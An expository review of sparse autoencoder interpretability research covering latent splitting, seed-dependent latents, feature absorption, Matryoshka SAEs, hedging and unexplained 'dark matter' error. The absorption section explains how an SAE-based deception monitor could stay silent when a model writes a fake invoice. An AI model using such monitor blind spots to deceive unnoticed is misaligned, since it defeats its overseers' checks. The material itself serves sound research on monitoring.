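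They call the blends molecules, and suggest that the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are molecules with a shared geographical atom. If so, the overlap between related latents should shrink once an SAE has enough capacity. It did in one of their tests, where the median cosine similarity between latents for words beginning with "a" followed by various second letters fell from 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,000. The general latent for words starting with "a" also got worse and then recovered as the SAEs grew.

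The decline disappeared when they let more latents fire in the smaller SAEs, which suggests that the sparsity setting caused much of the splitting. This matters for the stitching results because Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs kept about 43 latents active per token while their size grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents. Nobody knows whether a looser limit would have produced more atomic latents. If so, there may be less need for designs that build in a hierarchy, such as Matryoshka SAEs.

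Peng and colleagues studied only embedding models, and they named residual streams as a natural next test. When they broke small SAEs' latents down into atoms, they used their largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for the atoms, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They also suggested that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too high, but this is a prediction from the theory that they couldn't check without access to those SAEs.

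### The same data, a different random start

A canonical dictionary should also be unique, so two SAEs trained in the same way should learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the random initial weights differed.

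The order of latents within an SAE is arbitrary, so the researchers had to match them across SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents qualified. In an earlier post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, had reported 53% for a very similar comparison, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

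Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents were hard to interpret, but some were not. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar latent in another SAE fired on fragments of words, often in other languages. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that a different random start would have found, as Robert AIZI had feared after reading the Claude 3 Sonnet paper.

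This problem was worse for newer designs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap among TopK SAEs than among SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Leask and colleagues had found close matches for 94% of latents between L1-trained SAEs of the same size, though they compared only decoder directions and did not require one-to-one pairs. EleutherAI suggested that L1 training may be more consistent because it optimizes for sparsity less aggressively.

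Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The JumpReLU design, in the table below, learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
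|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain why the L1 latents are more stable. The SAEs in the second and fourth rows explain about the same variance, and the L1 latents are still more stable, although the L1 SAE needs nearly three times as many active latents. Researchers had adopted TopK because it reconstructs activations better at a given sparsity, but neither reconstruction nor sparsity shows whether an SAE would learn the same latents from a different random initialization.

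### What the unstable latents are

The unstable latents mattered less than you would expect from their number. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents because those fire so rarely. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% of the explanations for stable latents.

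Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random. This can happen because different sets of axes can describe the same space. On a flat map, for example, one person can give positions by north and east, and another by north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

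Insufficient training is another cause. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, their reconstruction was already close to that of the reference. But in BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents instead of the number on each token, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference by then. The share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs it rose from 28% to 47%.

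Two 2026 conference papers found the same gap between SAEs trained from different random starts. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reported that, with limited compute, reconstruction could seem to have converged while the decoders of two SAEs were hardly more alike than random ones.

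Liu also found that, with enough training, SAEs of very different sizes on Pythia-410M reached about the same agreement, between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random level. This casts some doubt on Paulo and Belrose's impression that SAEs diverge as they grow, since their larger SAEs may have needed longer training. But more training didn't completely remove the instability in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

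Researchers who can train several SAEs have a partial remedy for unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

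## September 2024: latents that stay silent when they should fire

A latent can have one clear meaning, reappear every time researchers retrain the SAE, and still fail to fire on many examples of its concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced some of these failures to a mechanism they called feature absorption. A general latent, such as one for words starting with S, stops firing on particular words that have latents of their own.

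### The first letter of a word

The team chose a property that a simple program can label without human judgement, the first letter of each word-like token in a model's vocabulary. This let them count the cases a latent missed as well as those it caught. Much earlier work had looked only at the text on which a latent fires most strongly, where misses can't appear.

The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which names first letters accurately when its prompt includes a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They trained linear probes to read a word's first letter from the residual stream at that word, using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, picking for each letter the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. One or two latents usually stood out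 clearly, and choosing latents by how well they classified words gave nearly the same results.

No SAE matched the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision but low recall, so they missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 had the opposite problem. The best L0 also varied by letter. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, while some others did best at around 30 to 50.

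### The latent that skipped "short"

In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In one test prompt, it fired on every S word except "short". Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead, as it did on "SHORT" and other variants.

Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent fired on other S words, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main latent did on those words.

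To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the others. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that it could not affect the answer. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant when they stripped out the part of its decoder direction that lay along the probe before removing it. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction to spell "short", and the SAE had put that direction inside a latent that seemed to concern only the word "short".

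The chess tests had no comparable evidence that the model used the information the probes found.

### Counting the cases

Not every gap in a latent's firing is absorption. One SAE had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, which is ordinary feature splitting and does little harm, because a user can easily find both. The researchers excluded such cases by measuring absorption in three steps:

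1. They trained a probe on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as one of the letter's main latents.
2. They collected the words on which none of the main latents fired, even though the linear probe on the full activation identified the letter correctly.
3. They estimated the effect of removing each latent that was active on those words. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

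The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classified correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but reported that a wide range of values would work about as well. In a typical case, the absorbing latent had an effect above 6, and every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. The rates varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The team also found absorption in SAEs it had trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, so the problem was not specific to Gemma Scope.

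These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure misses cases where the main latent fires very weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a revised version that detects both. The original measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so changing the activation at the word itself has little effect.

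### Why the training loss rewards absorption

Absorption lowers the training loss. Suppose the model has a general feature with direction $p$, such as "starts with S", and a specific feature with direction $c$, such as "the word short". The two directions have length one and are at right angles. The specific feature occurs only alongside the general one, in 20% of the general feature's cases. The activation is therefore $p + c$ in those cases and $p$ in the other 80%.

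An SAE could learn one latent for each feature. If both latents fire at strength 1, the general one every time and the specific one in 20% of cases, the average L1 penalty would be 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

The absorbing solution uses these weights:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | $p - c$ | $p$ |
| Specific | $\sqrt{2}\,c$ | $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ |

On an activation of $p$, the general latent computes $(p - c)\cdot p = 1$ and the specific one computes zero, so the reconstruction is $p$. On $p + c$, the general latent computes

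$$(p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

and does not fire. The specific latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying this by its decoder direction gives exactly $p + c$. Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower L1 cost:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.08$$

Since the reconstruction error is zero either way, even a very small weight on the sparsity penalty favors absorption. Training can also reach absorption gradually. If the general encoder subtracts only a fraction $\delta$ of $c$, and the specific latent's decoder includes the same fraction of $p$, the penalty on $p + c$ is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues proved a similar result without fixing the length of the decoder directions, which makes the reduction larger and brings the average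 penalty down to 1.0.

The argument also holds without an L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, absorption lets one active latent represent two features, which frees another to reduce the error elsewhere. The team found the same pattern in a small BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features. Wider SAEs have more absorption because they have room for a larger number of specific latents, each of which can fire in place of a general one in a few cases.

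### Toy models

In October, members of the team tested this explanation on four artificial features, all at right angles to one another, using an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only alongside another, in one-fifth of the other's cases, as in the calculation above. The SAE learned the absorbing solution. When both features were present, the general latent stayed at zero and the specific one fired at 1.42, almost exactly $\sqrt{2}$.

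Real features vary in strength, so they also tried letting the general feature's strength vary slightly. The following values are from the version in the paper:

| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The researchers called this partial absorption. The specific latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't reflect changes in their relative strength. At 1.27, it supplies about 0.78 of the general feature, and the general latent adds the rest. When the general feature's strength falls to 0.75, the general latent has nothing left to add. A monitor that ignored weak activations would miss all three cases where both features were present.

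Absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5% of its cases. With a mild sparsity penalty, the general latent still fired when both features were present, but at only about two-thirds of its usual strength. With a penalty four times as large, it did not fire in those cases. The specific latent then fired at 0.70 when its feature appeared alone, and because its decoder was an equal mix of both features' directions, it wrongly added about 0.5 of the absent general feature.

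The absorbing solution requires different encoder and decoder directions, so the researchers tied the weights, forcing each latent to use the same direction for both. Absorption disappeared. It also disappeared in a harder test with ten features in nine dimensions, though the reconstruction was no longer perfect. They had not yet tried tied weights on a real language model, where the loss in reconstruction might be larger.

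### Relying on a latent's silence

Absorption mostly doesn't reduce a latent's precision. When the S latent fires, the word probably starts with S, so reading the latent's strongest examples won't reveal anything wrong. But absorption is a problem for uses, such as safety monitoring, that treat a latent's failure to fire as evidence that the concept is absent. Chanin and colleagues gave bias and deceptive behaviour as examples of what a monitor would need to track fully.

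Suppose a developer monitors an SAE's deception latent, and the SAE also has a latent for fake invoices. If the fake-invoice latent has absorbed the deception direction, the deception latent may not fire when the model writes a fake invoice. A wider SAE could make this worse, because more kinds of deception would have their own latents. The developer could monitor those latents too, but would first have to know they existed.

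The absorbing latent still adds the deception direction to the reconstruction, so the information isn't lost. A developer could measure how much of that direction the reconstruction contains, regardless of which latents supplied it. But this amounts to a linear probe, which would work at least as well on the original activation.

The same problem affects attempts to change the model's behaviour. The team tried to make Gemma name a different first letter by switching off the correct letter's latent and switching on another's. This often worked at the best layers, but the averages hid that the edit succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce some of these failures, because switching off the S latent changes nothing on a word where it was already inactive. Explaining a computation as a short list of latents also becomes harder if one concept is spread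 over dozens of word-specific latents.

We don't know how common absorption is for concepts such as deception. First letters are close to a worst case, because the word "short" always starts with S, whereas few topics always involve deception. In the toy models, absorption also occurred without a perfect hierarchy, so it could still affect deception, but measuring it would be harder because instances of deception are harder to label than words that start with S.

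### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known repair, first presented in December 2024, is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how it works. The latents have a fixed order, and training asks the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the reconstruction loss is

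$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes. Early latents take part in every reconstruction, so training pushes them towards general concepts.

In the earlier example, suppose the smallest group has room for only the general latent. On an activation of $p + c$, the squared error is 1 if that latent fires, because $c$ is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. Going silent therefore adds 1 to the loss in 20% of cases, or 0.2 on average. If each group also has an L1 penalty, full absorption reduces the penalty by about 0.12$\lambda$ in the full dictionary and 0.2$\lambda$ in the small group. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total penalty falls by about 0.03 while the error rises by 0.2, so absorption no longer lowers the loss.

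The researchers followed one concept through SAEs of different sizes, trained on a small model of children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the general latent stopped firing on "Lily" because a new latent for that name fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for Lily and Sue, but also kept a general one that still fired on both names.

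On Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka SAE with an average of 40 active latents had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Both had 65,536 latents and used the same training data. On average, the Matryoshka SAE used one latent for each first letter, while the ordinary SAE used three. The Matryoshka design reduced the variance explained from 72% to 70% and made training take about 50% longer. With more active latents, the model's loss when its activations were replaced by the SAE's reconstruction was about the same for both designs.

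The researchers concluded that such faults come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. The fall in absorption is too large to dismiss, but some of their other evidence now looks weaker. They also reported that Matryoshka SAEs were much better at isolating single concepts, based on two scores that measure what happens when a few latents are removed. In a 2026 audit that did not cover the absorption score, Chanin found both of these scores unreliable. At some settings they got worse as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

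Tests on synthetic data independently support the Matryoshka design. Of the five kinds of SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on data with known features, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, even though they explained relatively little of the variance. Their advantage shrank at low L0, apparently because many latents died.

### Hedging

The small groups that prevent absorption create a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with too few latents to give every feature its own. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, the SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of the other feature into that latent.

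To see why, suppose the SAE in the same example has a single latent and must reconstruct $p$ in 80% of cases and $p + c$ in 20%. The direction that minimises the squared error is roughly $p + 0.24c$ rather than $p$. When the researchers trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the extra component never made the latent fire more often. Tied weights don't prevent this mixing either.

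| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Effect on a general latent | It misses some cases | It includes parts of other features |
| Worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |
| Features affected | Those in a hierarchy | Any that are correlated |

To measure hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and checked how far the old latents' decoder directions had shifted along the new ones. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size tested. The Matryoshka design reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the smallest group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a very narrow SAE.

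Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from a general latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the team tried to make them cancel by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent feature and three children, weighting the inner group at 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each group about three-quarters the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. The 2026 audit later rejected one of those scores, but probing and feature splitting also improved. The researchers did not expect one set of weights to suit every feature, and both faults remained.

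### Other hierarchies and other repairs

SAEs trained on images show absorption too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent for a general concept, such as tennis, fires whenever a latent for a more specific one, such as a tennis racket, does. They distinguished hard absorption, in which the general latent switches off, from soft absorption, in which it weakens as the specific one strengthens. Both forms damaged the hierarchies. In principle, a Matryoshka SAE's nested loss should discourage the soft form less than the hard one. Weakening a latent by 10% adds only 1% as much squared error as switching it off, so small reductions can still lower the total loss when it includes an L1 penalty.

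Sparsity can also eliminate the specific latents and leave only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this is cheaper. Suppose $k$ related concepts, such as apple and pear, are present together, and each has the shared direction for fruit plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Using a latent for each costs $\lambda k$ if every active latent costs $\lambda$. Using only the fruit latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

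$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $k = 1$ it never is, because the apple latent can represent both fruit and apple with no added penalty, as latent 1085 did for "short" and S. This use of "absorption" is almost the reverse of the 2024 one, so results about the two are easy to confuse. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings. Tests on real SAEs for Pythia-160M agreed with the predicted ordering, but the researchers developed the measure for these tests after finding that their preregistered one depended heavily on the number of concepts in each family.

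Reusing the early latents at every level also means that a mistaken early direction in a Matryoshka SAE carries its error into the later levels. *SAE++* (2026), which proposes a rival design for models that handle both images and text, proves this. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes another alternative, the Matching Pursuit SAE, which recovered a toy hierarchy with correlated features that Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct. But neither design identifies which latents are special cases of which others, so someone using a general latent as a monitor would still have to work out which specific latents to watch alongside it.

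## October 2024: the part of the activation left unexplained

Even an SAE with perfectly clear and reliable latents would fail to reconstruct part of each activation. Researchers came to call this remainder "dark matter". In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear formula could predict about half of it from the activation. The other half did not shrink as SAEs got larger.

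### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Chris Olah of Anthropic used the phrase "dark matter" in July 2024, in a short note in *Circuits Updates* (2024). The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. There might also be features for individual people, or for single passages the model had memorised. Olah compared the method to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and suggested that most features might be too rare for SAEs ever to find. He left open whether far more efficient methods could change this.

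Engels, Riggs and Tegmark used the phrase differently, to mean all the variance in the activations that an SAE fails to explain.

Rare features account for some of the unexplained variance, but nobody knows how much. Each one adds almost nothing to the average error, but many of them together could add a significant amount. If all features were equally strong and their frequencies followed Zipf's law, the features ranked from 12 million to 1.2 billion would contribute about 27% as much variance as the first 12 million. If rare features are weaker or fewer than that, they could make up very little of the unexplained variance even if they are most of the model's features.

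### The floor in OpenAI's scaling curves

OpenAI's June 2024 paper had already given a reason to think that larger SAEs would not explain everything. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the reconstruction error of their SAEs for GPT-4, and the fit improved substantially when they added a constant that does not depend on the number of latents. They called this constant the irreducible loss. With 128 active latents per token, their formula works out to roughly

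$$\text{error} \approx 2.14\,n^{-0.221} + 0.18$$

where $n$ is the total number of latents and an error of 1 means explaining none of the variance. For 16 million latents, the first term is about 0.05, so the constant makes up more than three-quarters of the error. Halving the first term would take about 23 times as many latents, and would lower the total only from 0.23 to about 0.20.

The constant surprised the team because a large enough SAE can reconstruct any activation, if only by giving each one its own latent, so the error must eventually fall below that constant. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones are so hard to learn that progress on them looks like no progress.

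They tested this idea by training SAEs on random Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for activations of the same size from GPT-2 small. Halving the error therefore takes about 34 million times as many latents for the noise, compared with about 14 times as many for the GPT-2 activations. Noise in the activations would produce a curve like the one they saw, but other things could too, and the team said it did not fully understand the constant.

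### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark looked at the error itself. For an activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, they defined the error vector as

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

They then used linear regression to find the matrix $B$ and the constant vector $c$ that best predict it:

$$e(x) \approx Bx + c$$

A good prediction could mean that the SAE has missed a feature. Suppose a model has two features at right angles and the SAE has a latent for only one of them. The error is then the other feature's part of the activation, and a matrix that keeps only that direction predicts it perfectly. If the SAE instead made unrelated mistakes on every token, no matrix would predict them.

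The researchers used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. They ran the model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the beginning of each passage, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regression on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest, so the results aren't due to overfitting.

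The regression explained between 30% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. It did worse for SAEs with more latents and for those that allowed more latents to fire. A linear probe on the activation predicted the error's squared length even better, explaining 86% to 95% of the variance. Except in the first few layers, the probe was much more accurate than predictions based on the token, the number of active latents, the model's loss or the activation's length.

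Shrinkage may account for some of the error's predictability, but not all of it. If an SAE's only fault were making every reconstruction 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation, which is perfectly predictable. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short. But if shrinkage were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the researchers measured about 0.5.

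Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error by a fixed number predicted much of the variation in a larger SAE's error from token to token. Researchers can therefore estimate which text a larger SAE will handle badly before training it.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The researchers used "linear error" for the part of the error that the regression predicts and "nonlinear error" for the rest. Among SAEs with about 60 active latents per token, linear error shrank as the number of latents grew, while nonlinear error stayed about the same, both as a fraction of the activation's variance and on individual tokens. Letting more latents fire reduced nonlinear error, just as OpenAI's constant falls slightly when more latents are active.

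To explain this, they modelled an activation as a sum of linear features $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a dense part that no small set of directions can describe. If the SAE has learned approximate versions of the $m$ most common features, $\hat{y}_i$ with strengths $\hat{w}_i$, the error has three parts:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

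The researchers use "introduced error" to mean mistakes the SAE makes about features it has already learned. The French-only token from the invented example at the start shows how this can happen. Its activation was (4, 0), but the cooking latent fired by mistake, so the reconstruction was (4.64, −1.52). The SAE had added a component of −1.52 along the law direction, where the activation had none.

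| Part of the error | As the SAE gets more latents | Where the researchers expected to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Shrinks | Mostly in the linear error |
| Dense part | Stays about the same | Mostly in the linear error |
| Introduced error | Stays about the same | Mostly in the nonlinear error |

They checked this sorting on artificial activations by passing an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known latents, through the SAE again. They removed latents to imitate missing features, and added noise to the input to imitate the dense part and to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise.

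But the sorting failed on a different set of artificial data, sums of random vectors drawn from a pool of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions. Even with no noise added, the share of variance explained changed with the number of missing features, though it should have stayed constant. The researchers thought random vectors were a poor imitation of real activations, and other work on GPT-2 supports this view.

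Superposition may offer a more general reason for caution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two rare features that share a single dimension. A ReLU can separate them almost perfectly, but no linear formula can explain more than half of either one's variance. Suppose one feature is positive along that dimension, the other is negative, and the SAE has learned only the positive one. The SAE's error is then just the missing feature, yet the regression would count half of its variance as nonlinear. Real features overlap much less, but there are many more of them. Some of the nonlinear error could be features that the SAE has not learned yet, although that would make it harder to explain why the nonlinear error doesn't shrink as SAEs grow.

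### Whether the nonlinear part differs in kind

One of several experiments comparing the two kinds of error tested how well a linear probe could predict a vector's squared length. The prediction can be exact if the vector is a sum of features that are at right angles and each either off or on at a fixed strength. With two features of strengths 3 and 4, for example, a probe with direction (3, 4) gives the correct squared lengths: 9 when only the first is active, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are. Probes predicted the squared lengths of real activations almost perfectly, as the linear representation hypothesis would predict. They did noticeably worse on the nonlinear error, which suggests that less of it is a sum of sparse features.

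The researchers also trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The errors came from an SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The latents from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still found a good deal of structure, explaining 41% of the variance, so calling this error different in kind may be too strong.

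Leaving out the nonlinear error also harms the model's predictions. Gurnee had measured the damage done by the whole error, and Engels, Riggs and Tegmark measured each part's contribution by adding the parts back to the reconstruction separately. Each part reduced the damage to next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more than its size would predict.

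Knowing the size of a small SAE's nonlinear error helped predict a larger SAE's error on the same token, reducing the unexplained variance in that prediction by up to 5%. This fits the idea that the nonlinear part of the error is what remains as SAEs grow, though the improvement is modest.

### Attempts to reduce it

If SAEs introduce some of the error themselves, better SAEs should reduce it. The researchers first replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for a good combination of latents for each token. They kept the decoder directions and the number of active latents fixed. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but hardly changed the nonlinear error. If their way of separating the errors is right, the nonlinear error does not come mainly from the encoder picking the wrong latents. It could still come mainly from the decoder directions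 or the limit on active latents.

They then tried to predict the error from the outputs of SAEs on neighbouring parts of the model, including the previous layer, the attention layer and the MLP layer. This explained up to about 10% of the total error. The method could help researchers who trace circuits, because they often already have SAEs for all these parts and need to account for as much of the error as possible.

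The researchers concluded that SAEs could still be made "better, not just bigger". They were confident that introduced error exists and is separate from the dense part, but not about the size of either. Most of their experiments used one layer of one model.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some of a model's features may not be single directions. In May 2024, Engels and a different group of co-authors reported that Mistral and Llama, two families of open language models, represent some concepts as circles. For example, the days of the week and the months of the year each lie around a circle in order. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single decoder direction can represent it.

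Olah replied in the same set of July notes that this did not threaten most interpretability work. Anthropic's earlier definition of a linear representation had combined two claims, that each feature has one dimension and that features behave linearly. Behaving linearly means that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. Olah thought this second property was the important one, and that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if it failed. A circle can have this property, in which case each point on it defines a direction with a fixed meaning, such as Tuesday, that a probe can still read.

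Circles make it harder to say what a complete list of features would contain. If the model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle has infinitely many directions and none is special. An SAE can only approximate the circle. If one latent fires at a time and the latents are evenly spaced around the circle, seven latents leave about 6% of the squared length unexplained on average, and 14 leave less than 2%. A larger SAE can always add more latents, so this kind of feature splitting has no natural end.

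For the same reason, circles are a poor explanation for an error that stays constant as SAEs grow. They also wouldn't count as dense in the October model, because a circle fits in a two-dimensional subspace. Something like the "onion-like" representations that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found would be a better candidate for the dense part, because those do not fit in a linear subspace. But they found them in recurrent neural networks trained on a synthetic task, which does not show that language models have them too.

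Olah raised a possible link between curved features and the unexplained variance. A model may bend a circle into extra dimensions to make neighbouring points easier to tell apart. A researcher who sees a clean circle in the first few dimensions might dismiss the others as noise, although the points would not be the right distance apart without them.

### SAEs trained on one subject

An obvious way to capture rare features is to train on text where they are common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with 9,200 tokens of physics text and used a search system to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a general web collection. They then trained an existing SAE for Gemma 2B further on this text. The specialised SAE damaged the model's predictions less than one trained further on the general collection, both on physics papers and on physics questions in a different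 format. More of its latents also promoted rare physics words.

Their practical test used a classifier built on Pythia-70M and trained to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied on gender. The researchers removed latents that carried gender information and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession, which was 24.4% before the removal.

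| Latents removed from | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General SAEs | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General SAEs cut to an eighth of their size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| The same small SAEs after specialised training | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The 12.5-point gain for the full-sized SAEs shrank to half a point once the researchers retrained the classifier. Specialised training made a large and lasting difference only when the SAEs were too small. Gender and profession are also common concepts, so the test provides little evidence about finding rare ones.

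Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more weight to the worst-reconstructed examples. If $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$ of $N$, the new loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{tL_i}\right)$$

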